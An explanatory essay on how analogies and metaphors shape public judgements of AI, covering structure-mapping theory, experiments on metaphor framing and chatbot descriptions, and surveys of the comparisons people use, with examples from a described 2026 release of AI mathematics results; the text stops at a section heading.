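# How analogies shape public views of what AI can do, and which comparisons mislead

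## What an analogy is and how it turns into a judgement

An analogy explains or judges an unfamiliar thing by comparing it to a familiar one. People rely on analogies most when they cannot examine the thing itself, and few people can examine an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Someone who will never read an AI's proof or see a chatbot's code may still hear the proof compared to the moon landing and the chatbot to a parrot, and form a firm idea of what AI can do.

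Experts also use analogies to judge AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released more than 350 AI-generated results on open problems in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Henry Wilton called the release a tsunami. He wrote that mathematicians had built up their stock of open problems over decades and centuries, and that these problems gave the field its goals and its measure of progress. The release, he said, had left them no time to prepare. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used a different comparison. The Association for Human Mathematics had complained that mathematicians never asked for this work. Aaronson invited readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian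 who sent him pages of strange formulas in 1913: "who asked *you* to prove all these bizarre new identities?"

The two men hardly differ over what the AI did. Wilton had not yet read the papers in detail, and Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. But the tsunami analogy makes readers worry about what will survive, while the Ramanujan analogy makes them wonder how anyone could be so ungrateful.

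A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and work through problems. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. It runs code or looks something up, uses the result to choose its next step, and sometimes continues for days. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to settle a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have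 to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about.

### Structure-mapping

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the most influential account of how a comparison yields a conclusion. The familiar thing is the source (Gentner called it the "base"), and the unfamiliar thing is the target. The mapping pairs the parts and relations of the source with those of the target. In Wilton's comparison, the wave is the source and OpenAI's release is the target. The water pairs with the flood of papers, and the town on the shore pairs with the mathematical community.

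The strength of an analogy depends on the relations two things share rather than the number of features they have in common. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) illustrates this with arithmetic. Three is to six as two is to four, and also as two hundred is to four hundred. People don't find the second version worse, although 3 has much more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great" matters. In the same way, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. The analogy would be no better if both were also cylindrical.

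Gentner's theory depends on a distinction between types of fact. An attribute is a property of a single object, such as the sun being yellow. A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects relations to each other, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve". According to Gentner, people interpreting an analogy discard the attributes, try to keep the relations, and favour relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. This last preference is called the systematicity principle, and in practice it means that people favour chains of cause and effect.

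Early evidence came from people who wrote explanations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb". Their answers mostly described relations, and they gave higher aptness ratings to analogies for which they had written more relational information. This is only a correlation, but later experiments support the preference for connected systems. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists that preference among the points on which researchers largely agree.

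The same entry describes the process in three steps. First, a person retrieves a source from memory. Then they map it onto the target by matching the relations in the two. Anything else that is connected to those relations in the source but missing from the target is carried over as a candidate inference. Last, the person should evaluate the result.

A comparison turns into a judgement through the candidate inference. Someone who accepts Ramanujan as the source for an analogy with OpenAI sees that both sent mathematicians results they had not requested. Mathematicians went on to study Ramanujan's formulas for generations and found them well worth having. The person then infers the same about OpenAI's papers from the comparison alone, since there has not been time for anyone to observe it.

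### The atom and the solar system

Gentner's main worked example is the Rutherford model of the atom, which likens the hydrogen atom to the solar system. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. People don't carry over the sun's yellowness, because it is an attribute rather than a relation. But they also leave out heat, even though "the sun is hotter than the planet" is a relation with the same form as "the sun is more massive than the planet", which they do carry over.

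The reason is that mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolving, so that a change in one disturbs the others. Weaken the attraction and the planet moves outward. Make the planet the heavier body and the sun will revolve around it. Heat plays no part in any of this. The equations make the connection explicit. For the sun (s) and a planet (p):

F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

And for the nucleus (n) and the electron (e), counting only the size of the force:

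F = k·qₙ·qₑ / R² = mₑ·aₑ = mₙ·aₙ

Here F is the force, R the distance, m a mass, q an electric charge and a an acceleration; G and k are constants. The two lines have the same mathematical form. In both, the two bodies feel the same force, so the lighter one accelerates more and does nearly all the moving.

Several of the inferences are correct. The nucleus attracts the electron, the attraction falls off with the square of the distance, and the nucleus of hydrogen is about 1,800 times as massive as the electron. Other inferences failed, and physicists needed about fifteen years to sort them out. A planet can orbit for billions of years, but by the physics of Rutherford's day, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and spiral inward in a tiny fraction of a second. A planet can also orbit at any distance, whereas the electron in an atom can have only certain energies.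 Quantum mechanics finally eliminated the orbit itself, since the electron has no definite path, only probabilities of being found in different places.

The bad inferences belonged to the same connected system of relations as the good ones. "Revolves around", for example, is about as central to the solar system as a relation can be. Gentner was explicit that the mapping rules only generate candidate inferences, and that whether to believe them is a separate question. Systematicity predicts which conclusions people will draw from a comparison, but checking whether those conclusions are true requires examining the target, and a later section explains how.

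### Why the wrong source comes to mind

All this assumes that a person thinks of a suitable source, but people often have one in memory and don't think of it. In the classic demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

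The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before attempting the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so the general splits the army into small groups, which advance along different roads and arrive together. A siege has nothing to do with surgery on the surface, but the relations within the two problems are nearly the same, because in both, small forces converge on a target from different directions.

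| What the students had | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% |
| Parade story, with a hint to use it | 49% |
| Fortress story memorised along with two others, with a hint | 92% |
| The same, without a hint | 20% |
| Fortress story memorised alone, before any hint | 43% |
| The same students, after a hint | 76% |

The parade story has the same general, fortress and roads, and the army splits up in the same way, but now the general wants to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. Because the problem changes while the setting stays the same, the drop from 76% to 49% is a fair measure of what relational similarity contributes.

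The gap between 92% and 20% is more striking, though the groups were small, at 12 and 15 students. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but most of those without the hint did not connect it with the tumour. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of the 15 had done so. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the 1980 experiments and a second set from 1983 as showing that about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% with a story but no prompt, and roughly another 50% once they are told to use the story.

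The 1983 experiments also tested ways to increase spontaneous use of an analogy. According to Needham and Begg (1991), stating the principle or drawing a diagram of it did little. Reading two such stories did help, presumably because it made the shared principle easier to see. Even this benefit was fragile, as other researchers found no spontaneous transfer when a new experimenter presented the puzzle in a different ink and typeface.

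A source comes to mind mostly because of surface similarity, meaning likeness of appearance, setting or wording. Some psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary life, and that people produce plenty of good analogies when they want to persuade somebody. Gentner's 2025 entry describes a study that addressed this objection by using popular films its participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asking for a persuasive analogy. When the new situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants drew on the film, compared with 30% when only the relations matched.

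Surface similarity is a reasonable guide, since things that look alike often work alike. Experts also get better at finding purely relational matches in their own field. But most people who judge AI are not experts, and AI can look like something that works differently. A chatbot answers in fluent sentences, so the comparison that comes most readily to mind is a person.

The 1980 study also found that a good analogy crowds out other ideas. Of the students given no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those given the fortress story. A poor analogy also transfers as readily as a good one. In one experiment, students first had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of those who proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, 42% went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 14% of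 the rest. That treatment cannot work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue would receive the same dose.

### Metaphors, equivalence claims and forecasts

Not every comparison is an analogy. "That star system is like ours" is a statement of literal similarity, in which both attributes and relations carry over. "A sunflower looks like the sun" is what Gentner calls a match of mere appearance, and it supports no further conclusions about sunflowers. Most metaphors are relational, and Gentner treats them as essentially analogies. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he does not mean that she is hot and gaseous. Other metaphors convey a single attribute, as when "she's a giraffe" means that she is tall. Wilton's tsunami metaphor is relational because it means that something sudden is destroying structures that took a long time to build. Metaphors are difficult to deal with in practice because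 a speaker can always retreat from an inference by saying that it was only a figure of speech.

An equivalence claim states an AI result as a quantity of something familiar. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) relays the claim that OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Such a claim is correct if its conversion rate is correct, and unlike an analogy, it doesn't require matching relations between the two things.

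To forecast from similar past cases, a forecaster picks a class of cases, counts how often an outcome occurred in it, and expects about the same rate next time. Take the question of how many of the next hundred AI proofs will be withdrawn. Leech and colleagues report that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 results and repaired another 14. A forecaster could start with a guess of about one withdrawal per hundred, but should probably raise it, because four days is not long to find a mistake. Unlike an analogy, which argues from how one vivid case works, this kind of forecast uses many dull cases and needs no theory of how they work, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of class.

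### Capability and significance

People who disagree about an AI comparison are often answering different questions. Some are judging capability (what a system can do, how reliably, and over what range of tasks), while others are judging significance, or how much a result matters.

The October release shows how much a statement about capability can leave out. By Leech and colleagues' account, OpenAI put about 4,000 open problems to its model and got results on 372 of them, a little over 9%, across most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. So the system solves research problems all over mathematics, and it also came back empty-handed from nine problems in ten. Compare it with a great mathematician and the first fact comes through while the second disappears. (Then again, no great mathematician has attempted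 4,000 open problems.)

Significance is harder to define because the word has at least four meanings, and a result can be much more significant in one sense than in another.

Headlines favour difficulty as the basis for comparison. In The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says of one of the October proofs that a human who had found it would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. A problem's age is a rougher gauge of its difficulty. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts the age of the fluid-flow question at roughly 90 years.

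Human understanding can lag far behind a proof. The fluid-flow proof runs to 166 pages, and two weeks after its release the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). By contrast, human experts unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that OpenAI's model proved in the October batch, within two weeks. One mathematician described its implications as "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). For many mathematicians, understanding is what counts. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the geometer Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.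 On this point Wilton and Aaronson are closer than their analogies, a tsunami and Ramanujan, suggest. Wilton complains that OpenAI bypassed the journals and so left mathematicians unable to digest the results, and Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the enterprise.

So far there is little practical use. Kovac says in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that applications of the fluid-flow proof may be years away, if they ever come. Aaronson knows of no direct practical implication of any of the October results, but he thinks it a mistake to dwell on this, because people would find uses for the new ideas in those papers once they understood them. If he is right, anyone who dismisses the results as useless within weeks is judging too early.

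Finally, a result may matter for what it implies about future AI. Kai Williams (2026) asks in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* whether a proof can be a canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. That question is separate from what the proof shows about prime numbers. Similarly, an engineer who designs pipes can safely ignore the fluid-flow proof but might reasonably take an interest in the 88 hours.

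## Experiments on whether comparisons change opinions

Comparisons are common in the public debate about AI, but they may not change anyone's opinion. Someone who calls chatbots parrots may have had a low opinion of them before hearing the word. Framing experiments can test whether a comparison changes opinions. Researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings of the same matter, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

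In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published an experiment on whether historical analogies change opinions. Students read about an invented crisis, in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. One version hinted at the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials giving their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another version the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall. Rusk was the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Although a building's name has no bearing on whether to send troops, the students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

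These hints are purely surface similarities. Gilovich never claimed that the crisis resembled either war. The mention of boxcars was apparently enough to remind participants of one of those wars and influence which policy they favored.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, stated their comparisons outright. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find out where it came from and stop it spreading. The next question was whether people would apply the same remedies to crime.

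In another experiment, 485 students read a short report about the invented city of Addison, where murders had risen from 330 a year to more than 500. The statistics were the same for everyone, but half of the students read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and the other half that it was a virus "infecting" it. When the students proposed remedies, 74% of those who had read about the beast favoured enforcement, such as more police and harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who had read about the virus. The others favoured reforms, such as improving schools and reducing poverty. The 18-point difference between the two groups was larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

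This is an example of a candidate inference. The report contained no argument for prisons, but readers took a remedy that suits a beast and applied it to burglars. Hardly any noticed the metaphor's influence. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% underlined the metaphor. Most chose the crime figures, which were the same for everyone.

Four online experiments then narrowed down the cause.

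| What people read | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor in several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Metaphor in one word of the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but a synonym for "beast" or "virus" to find beforehand | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then the same choice | 31% | 36% |

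The effect appeared only when the report called crime a beast, which let readers map one onto the other. Thinking about beasts in the synonym task was not enough. In the last two experiments, people chose what to look into before advising the city instead of proposing a remedy, and "enforcement" means they chose the police or the prisons over schools or the economy. A metaphor in the report's opening sentence influenced that choice, but one in the closing sentence made no reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what follows it. If they are right, a comparison in a headline should influence readers more than the same comparison in the final paragraph.

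In further experiments, reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) gave readers a list of measures instead of asking them to write their own. The metaphor still influenced which measures readers thought best.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted the original findings. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, they pointed out that the one-word version of the report contained other metaphors, since the city's "defense systems have weakened" and it has "succumbed" to crime. These fit a beast or a virus equally well and could reinforce either comparison. The original experiments also had no neutral version and did not record what people thought before reading. The researchers therefore wrote six versions of the report, describing crime as a beast, a virus or simply a problem, with or without the supporting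 metaphors. They ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people.

The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, 53% of participants who read the beast metaphor and 55% of those who read the virus metaphor ranked an enforcement measure first. That experiment had enough participants to have about an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

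Opinions did change, though, in the two experiments that measured them both before and after reading. Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two measures involved enforcement. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever version people had read. They attributed the rise to simply reading about crime. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. The first question was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about a single city where crime was soaring, so people might reasonably answer them differently.

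The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied the following year in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They traced the disagreement to one of the five measures on the list, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, which everyone had counted as enforcement. In 2011 a small group of raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but 242 new raters in 2014 placed it at 37. Ratings of the other four measures had barely changed. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in the largest of the Amsterdam group's experiments and in a new one of their own.

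Recoding data after seeing the result gives researchers a lot of room to find what they hoped for. The other new experiment is more persuasive because it avoids this problem. In it, 521 people had only two measures to choose from, street patrols and school reform, and the metaphor again had the predicted effect. The researchers also objected to the neutral version. "Crime is a problem" is literal, but it also differs from "crime is a beast" in vividness and in how serious it makes crime sound.

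So the effect is probably real, but it can't be very strong if it appears or disappears depending on how neighbourhood watch is classified. This fits a 2002 analysis in which Pradeep Sopory and James Price Dillard pooled the experiments then available on whether metaphorical messages persuade people better than literal ones. They found a slight advantage for metaphor, a correlation of about 0.07, which is roughly the difference between 46.5% and 53.5% of people agreeing with something. On the same scale, the gap between 74% and 56% in the first crime experiment is about 0.18.

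### What people expect of a chatbot and how they use it

Addison was fictional, so readers could not check whether crime there behaved like a beast. People can use a chatbot themselves and see how well a description fits it.

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked 140 Americans to plan a holiday with a travel bot. Before the chat, most participants read a sentence saying that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. The rest read no comparison. The bot was actually one of five customer-support professionals, who looked up flights and hotels in a database and did not know which description the participant had read. The advantage of this setup, known as a Wizard of Oz design, is that everyone got the same competent service.

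On a scale from 1 to 5, people expected less of the AI when it was compared to a toddler or a teenager than when compared to an executive or a professional, but the order reversed after the chat.

| Average score from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability reported after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
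| Interest in trying it, from people who never did | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Psychologists had two competing theories of how a description would affect people's experience of a bot. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description should improve the experience. According to contrast theory, they judge the gap between what they expected and what they got. The results for competence fit contrast theory, since people were more impressed by a bot when a comparison, such as to a toddler, had led them to expect less of it. Descriptions that suggested warmth had the effect assimilation theory predicts. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot they expected to be friendly, and wrote it longer messages.

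A second experiment, with 120 people, tested five levels of competence, from toddler to trained professional. The benefit came almost entirely from the toddler comparison. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 in that group and between 3.35 and 3.55 in the young student, recent graduate and trained professional groups.

The last row of the table comes from a third experiment, in which 80 people read a description of the bot without chatting with it. They had little interest in trying a bot described as a toddler. A company that compares its product to an expert will therefore attract more users and disappoint more of them. The groups were small, with about 20 people each in the second and third experiments. The hidden humans also did their narrow job well, and Khadpe and colleagues did not test a bot that did its job badly, so the advantage of the toddler comparison may not extend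 to a bot that performs like a toddler.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on opinions of real language models. In November 2024, 470 American adults without expertise in AI watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and went through the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and the same short account of how the models learn from data. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

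The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing things or reasoning (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, did not rise and stayed close to the bottom of the scale. So viewers applied the comparison selectively, attributing a companion's mental capacities to AI but not its bodily ones, much as the atom analogy leaves out the sun's heat.

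The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues removed those five, so viewers had inferred capacities that the video didn't mention.

The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings below those of people who had seen no video, but they did make viewers more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. Trust in the model's answers was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). People can evidently credit a system with more of a mind and trust its answers less, whereas many critics of human-like descriptions assume that crediting it with more of a mind leads to more trust.

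Nine months later the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. People answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Theta was wrong half the time, and half of its responses contradicted themselves.

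The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities. It had no detectable effect on how often people went along with Theta.

| Video | Share of answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

People's agreement with Theta depended on the response itself. They agreed 85% of the time when its reasoning was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Only the machine video changed this pattern. In that group, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%, so thinking of a language model as a machine may have made people slightly more likely to notice a contradiction or act on it.

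Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effect. Among participants who watched the companion video, those who then answered eight questions with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who only watched the video (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. Theta was unusually unreliable, however, and people who use a better model might come away more impressed than they were before.

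### Changing the words or changing the claims

The companion video differed from the others in both its wording and its claims about language models. An experiment has to keep the claims fixed to measure the effect of wording alone.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took excerpts from real articles, three on language models and three on recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They edited each set into two versions, one that described the technology in human-like terms and one that avoided them. For example, the human-like version states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Each version was seven or eight pages long and explained the technology without arguing for or against AI.

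Between January and May 2026 the researchers recruited 900 Americans online. They kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right, so these were people who had actually read the texts. Participants answered questions before and after reading, on five subjects:

- who is responsible when the use of AI causes harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match and replace human workers, including doctors and teachers
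- how well safety testing works
- whether AI is good or bad for society

These gave 13 measures in all. For each one, the effect of the wording is the change in the human-like group minus the change in the plain group:

effect = (after − before, human-like) − (after − before, plain)

An ordinary significance test is awkward for this purpose, because a failure to find an effect may only mean that the sample was too small. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can also count in favour of there being no effect:

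Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if the wording makes no difference / probability of the data if it does

A factor of 5 means the answers were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. A factor near 1 favors neither possibility. The calculation assumes a size for a real effect, and the results changed little when the researchers halved that size or increased it by half.

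When the results for language models and recommendation systems were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, but one weak result among 13 measures is about what chance would produce. For recommendation systems alone, the evidence favoured no effect on ten measures and was inconclusive on three.

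To check whether opinions about AI can change during a survey at all, the researchers gave another 97 of the 815 participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers. After reading them, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (with a factor of about 37). These results show that opinions about AI can change, though Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence for a change is, not how far opinion moved.

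One of the alarming passages included the claim that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The study can't show whether this comparison changed opinions, because it was one line among many pages of warnings and no group read the same pages without it. The researchers also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group. For safety testing, the questions asked before and after reading were different and always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. The result for society is more reliable, since that question was the same both times.

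The alarming articles worsened people's opinions of AI but did not clearly make them think it more capable. On the combined measure of whether AI will match and replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about humans losing control of AI, although one would expect articles about catastrophe to affect those views in particular.

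An earlier study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), also found little effect of human-like wording. It used eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal advisers or two kinds of self-driving vehicle, and described each product in both human-like and plain terms. The human-like descriptions used words for thinking, acting or communicating, or biological terms such as "neural". Each of the 954 participants chose between the products in every pair, with one described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. Some chose the product they would trust more themselves, some chose the one likely to give users better results, and some answered both questions.

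If the wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like description half the time. They chose it 51% of the time on personal trust and 51% on results, neither reliably different from half. But people leaned towards the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, and in one round towards the plain descriptions of drones.

Participants' comments help explain why the wording had so little influence. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. One participant would sooner trust AI to transport goods than people. Whether a vehicle carries freight or passengers matters much more than whether it "decides" or "computes". Such large differences between the products could also hide a small effect of the wording, which is a weakness of the design. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the subject the same, and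 they still found almost no effect.

Advocacy groups also test comparisons, but for a different purpose. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, the FrameWorks Institute (2026), an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, recommends calling AI an "echo" and an "amplifier" of society's biases, and defining it as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, without human awareness or consciousness. These recommendations aim to build support for regulation and for using AI in the public interest.

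The recommendations draw on interviews, focus groups and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. In early interviews the institute tried comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a woodworking saw. In the surveys, people read a short message or none and then rated their agreement with various statements. The methods supplement from the FrameWorks Institute reports these changes relative to people who read nothing:

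| Message | Statement | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |

Both messages in the first two rows use the echo metaphor, but only the one about powerful people had a statistically significant effect. The difference seems to come from the added claim about powerful people, not from the word "echo". Readers also see the claim that AI causes harm just before answering whether it does, so some will agree because they have just read it. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the institute would have needed a message with the same claims in literal language.

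The surveys also don't show whether anyone came to judge AI more accurately. The list of "misconceptions" includes "AI can think and reason just like humans can" and "AI can develop a consciousness". The institute treats both as false, though what counts as thinking is disputed and nobody knows whether a machine could be conscious. A message that lowers agreement with these statements has persuaded people but hasn't necessarily informed them. The institute itself warns that people who hear that AI is only data processing may conclude that it makes no mistakes.

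### Why the results differ

Comparisons may change opinions when they give people a new reason to answer one way or the other, which would help explain why these experiments seem to contradict each other on whether language affects opinion. Calling crime a beast suggests caging it and calling it a virus suggests curing it, and the crime experiments asked people for a remedy. The companion video implied a mind, and the survey asked about minds. By contrast, "how they think" has no obvious bearing on who is to blame when a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. The synonym task fits this explanation, since the word "beast" had no effect when it led to no conclusion about crime.

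This also explains why content tends to change opinions more than wording does. An article about catastrophe or a message about control of AI by the powerful gives readers reasons directly, while a metaphor has to get readers to supply the reasons themselves. When a metaphor succeeds, readers may not notice its influence, as the students who underlined the statistics did not. But changing a single word in a long text will often have no effect on opinions if the text's claims stay the same. On this reading, the results of Hou and colleagues are good evidence against worrying over every "thinks" and "learns" in a news story. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of calling AI a parrot or an alien, because those words make claims of their own.

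Familiarity probably matters too. By 2026 most participants in a survey about language models had already used one or had a settled opinion, and a few pages of text had to compete with that. In the travel experiment, a quarter of an hour's use reversed the effect of the description. If experience corrects comparisons, the most influential ones should be about things people can't try. Anyone can ask a chatbot to plan a holiday, but very few people can check whether a 166-page proof about fluid flow deserves its headlines. This is a guess, since no experiment here tested it directly.

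All of these studies also measured the effect of a single session, whereas people outside the laboratory hear the same comparisons for years. A tiny effect could accumulate, and the crime experiments suggest how. Readers of the beast version went looking for information about police and prisons, which might have strengthened the view they started with. But the effect could equally fade within a day, or rival comparisons could cancel each other out. People in the control groups, who read a plain description of AI, have also heard it called a brain many times before, so finding that one more exposure changes nothing doesn't show that the earlier ones had no effect.

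Finally, a change in opinion need not change behaviour. The companion video made people credit language models with more of a mind, yet they followed Theta's answers about as often as everyone else. The choice to try a product seems easier to influence, since people said they were much keener on the executive than on the toddler. Both results concern low-stakes decisions, so they are weak evidence of how people vote or choose a career.

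None of the experiments described here varied a milestone comparison, in which someone likens an AI result to a famous past achievement. The closest was the line about nuclear weapons, which concerned AI's power in general. A direct test would be inexpensive. Three groups would read the same account of an AI proof, but one group's version would include a sentence comparing it to the moon landing and another's would include a sentence comparing it to a chess computer's victory. All three groups would then estimate how hard the problem was, how useful the proof is and what the same system could do next. The last estimate is the most important because the moon landing was a single feat by a huge organisation, and readers who assume the same of the proof might conclude that the AI could not easily produce another.

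## What the public compares AI to

In those experiments the researchers chose the comparison, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people choose their own in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month, 12,933 in all, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Technical problems interrupted the collection, which they count as 12 months of answers. Participants read the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...".

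The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using a chatbot to answer the question. They also had ChatGPT answer it 100 times and removed 276 responses that closely resembled its answers. That left about 11,790 metaphors.

### Twenty groups of metaphors

A language model converted each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar numbers to metaphors with similar meanings. A clustering program then found 50 groups of similar metaphors and left about a fifth of the metaphors ungrouped. The researchers merged the groups by hand until they agreed on 20. For example, they merged metaphors about a chef combining ingredients with metaphors about stringing ideas together, and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough. About 10% remained ungrouped.

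Six groups cover just over half of the answers.

| Group | Share | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |

The other 14 range from libraries (5%) and genies (4%) to thieves, which only 57 people chose. Comparisons that are famous in expert debate are rare here. The animal group, which includes parrots and trained dogs, makes up only 2%, and no group is about electricity or the atomic bomb. This is partly because the question asked how AI works, which leads people to name something that works in a similar way, while electricity is usually a comparison for AI's effects.

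People in the same group may also disagree. One participant in the friend group called AI a friend "you never had, but maybe never wanted".

### Scoring warmth, competence and human-likeness

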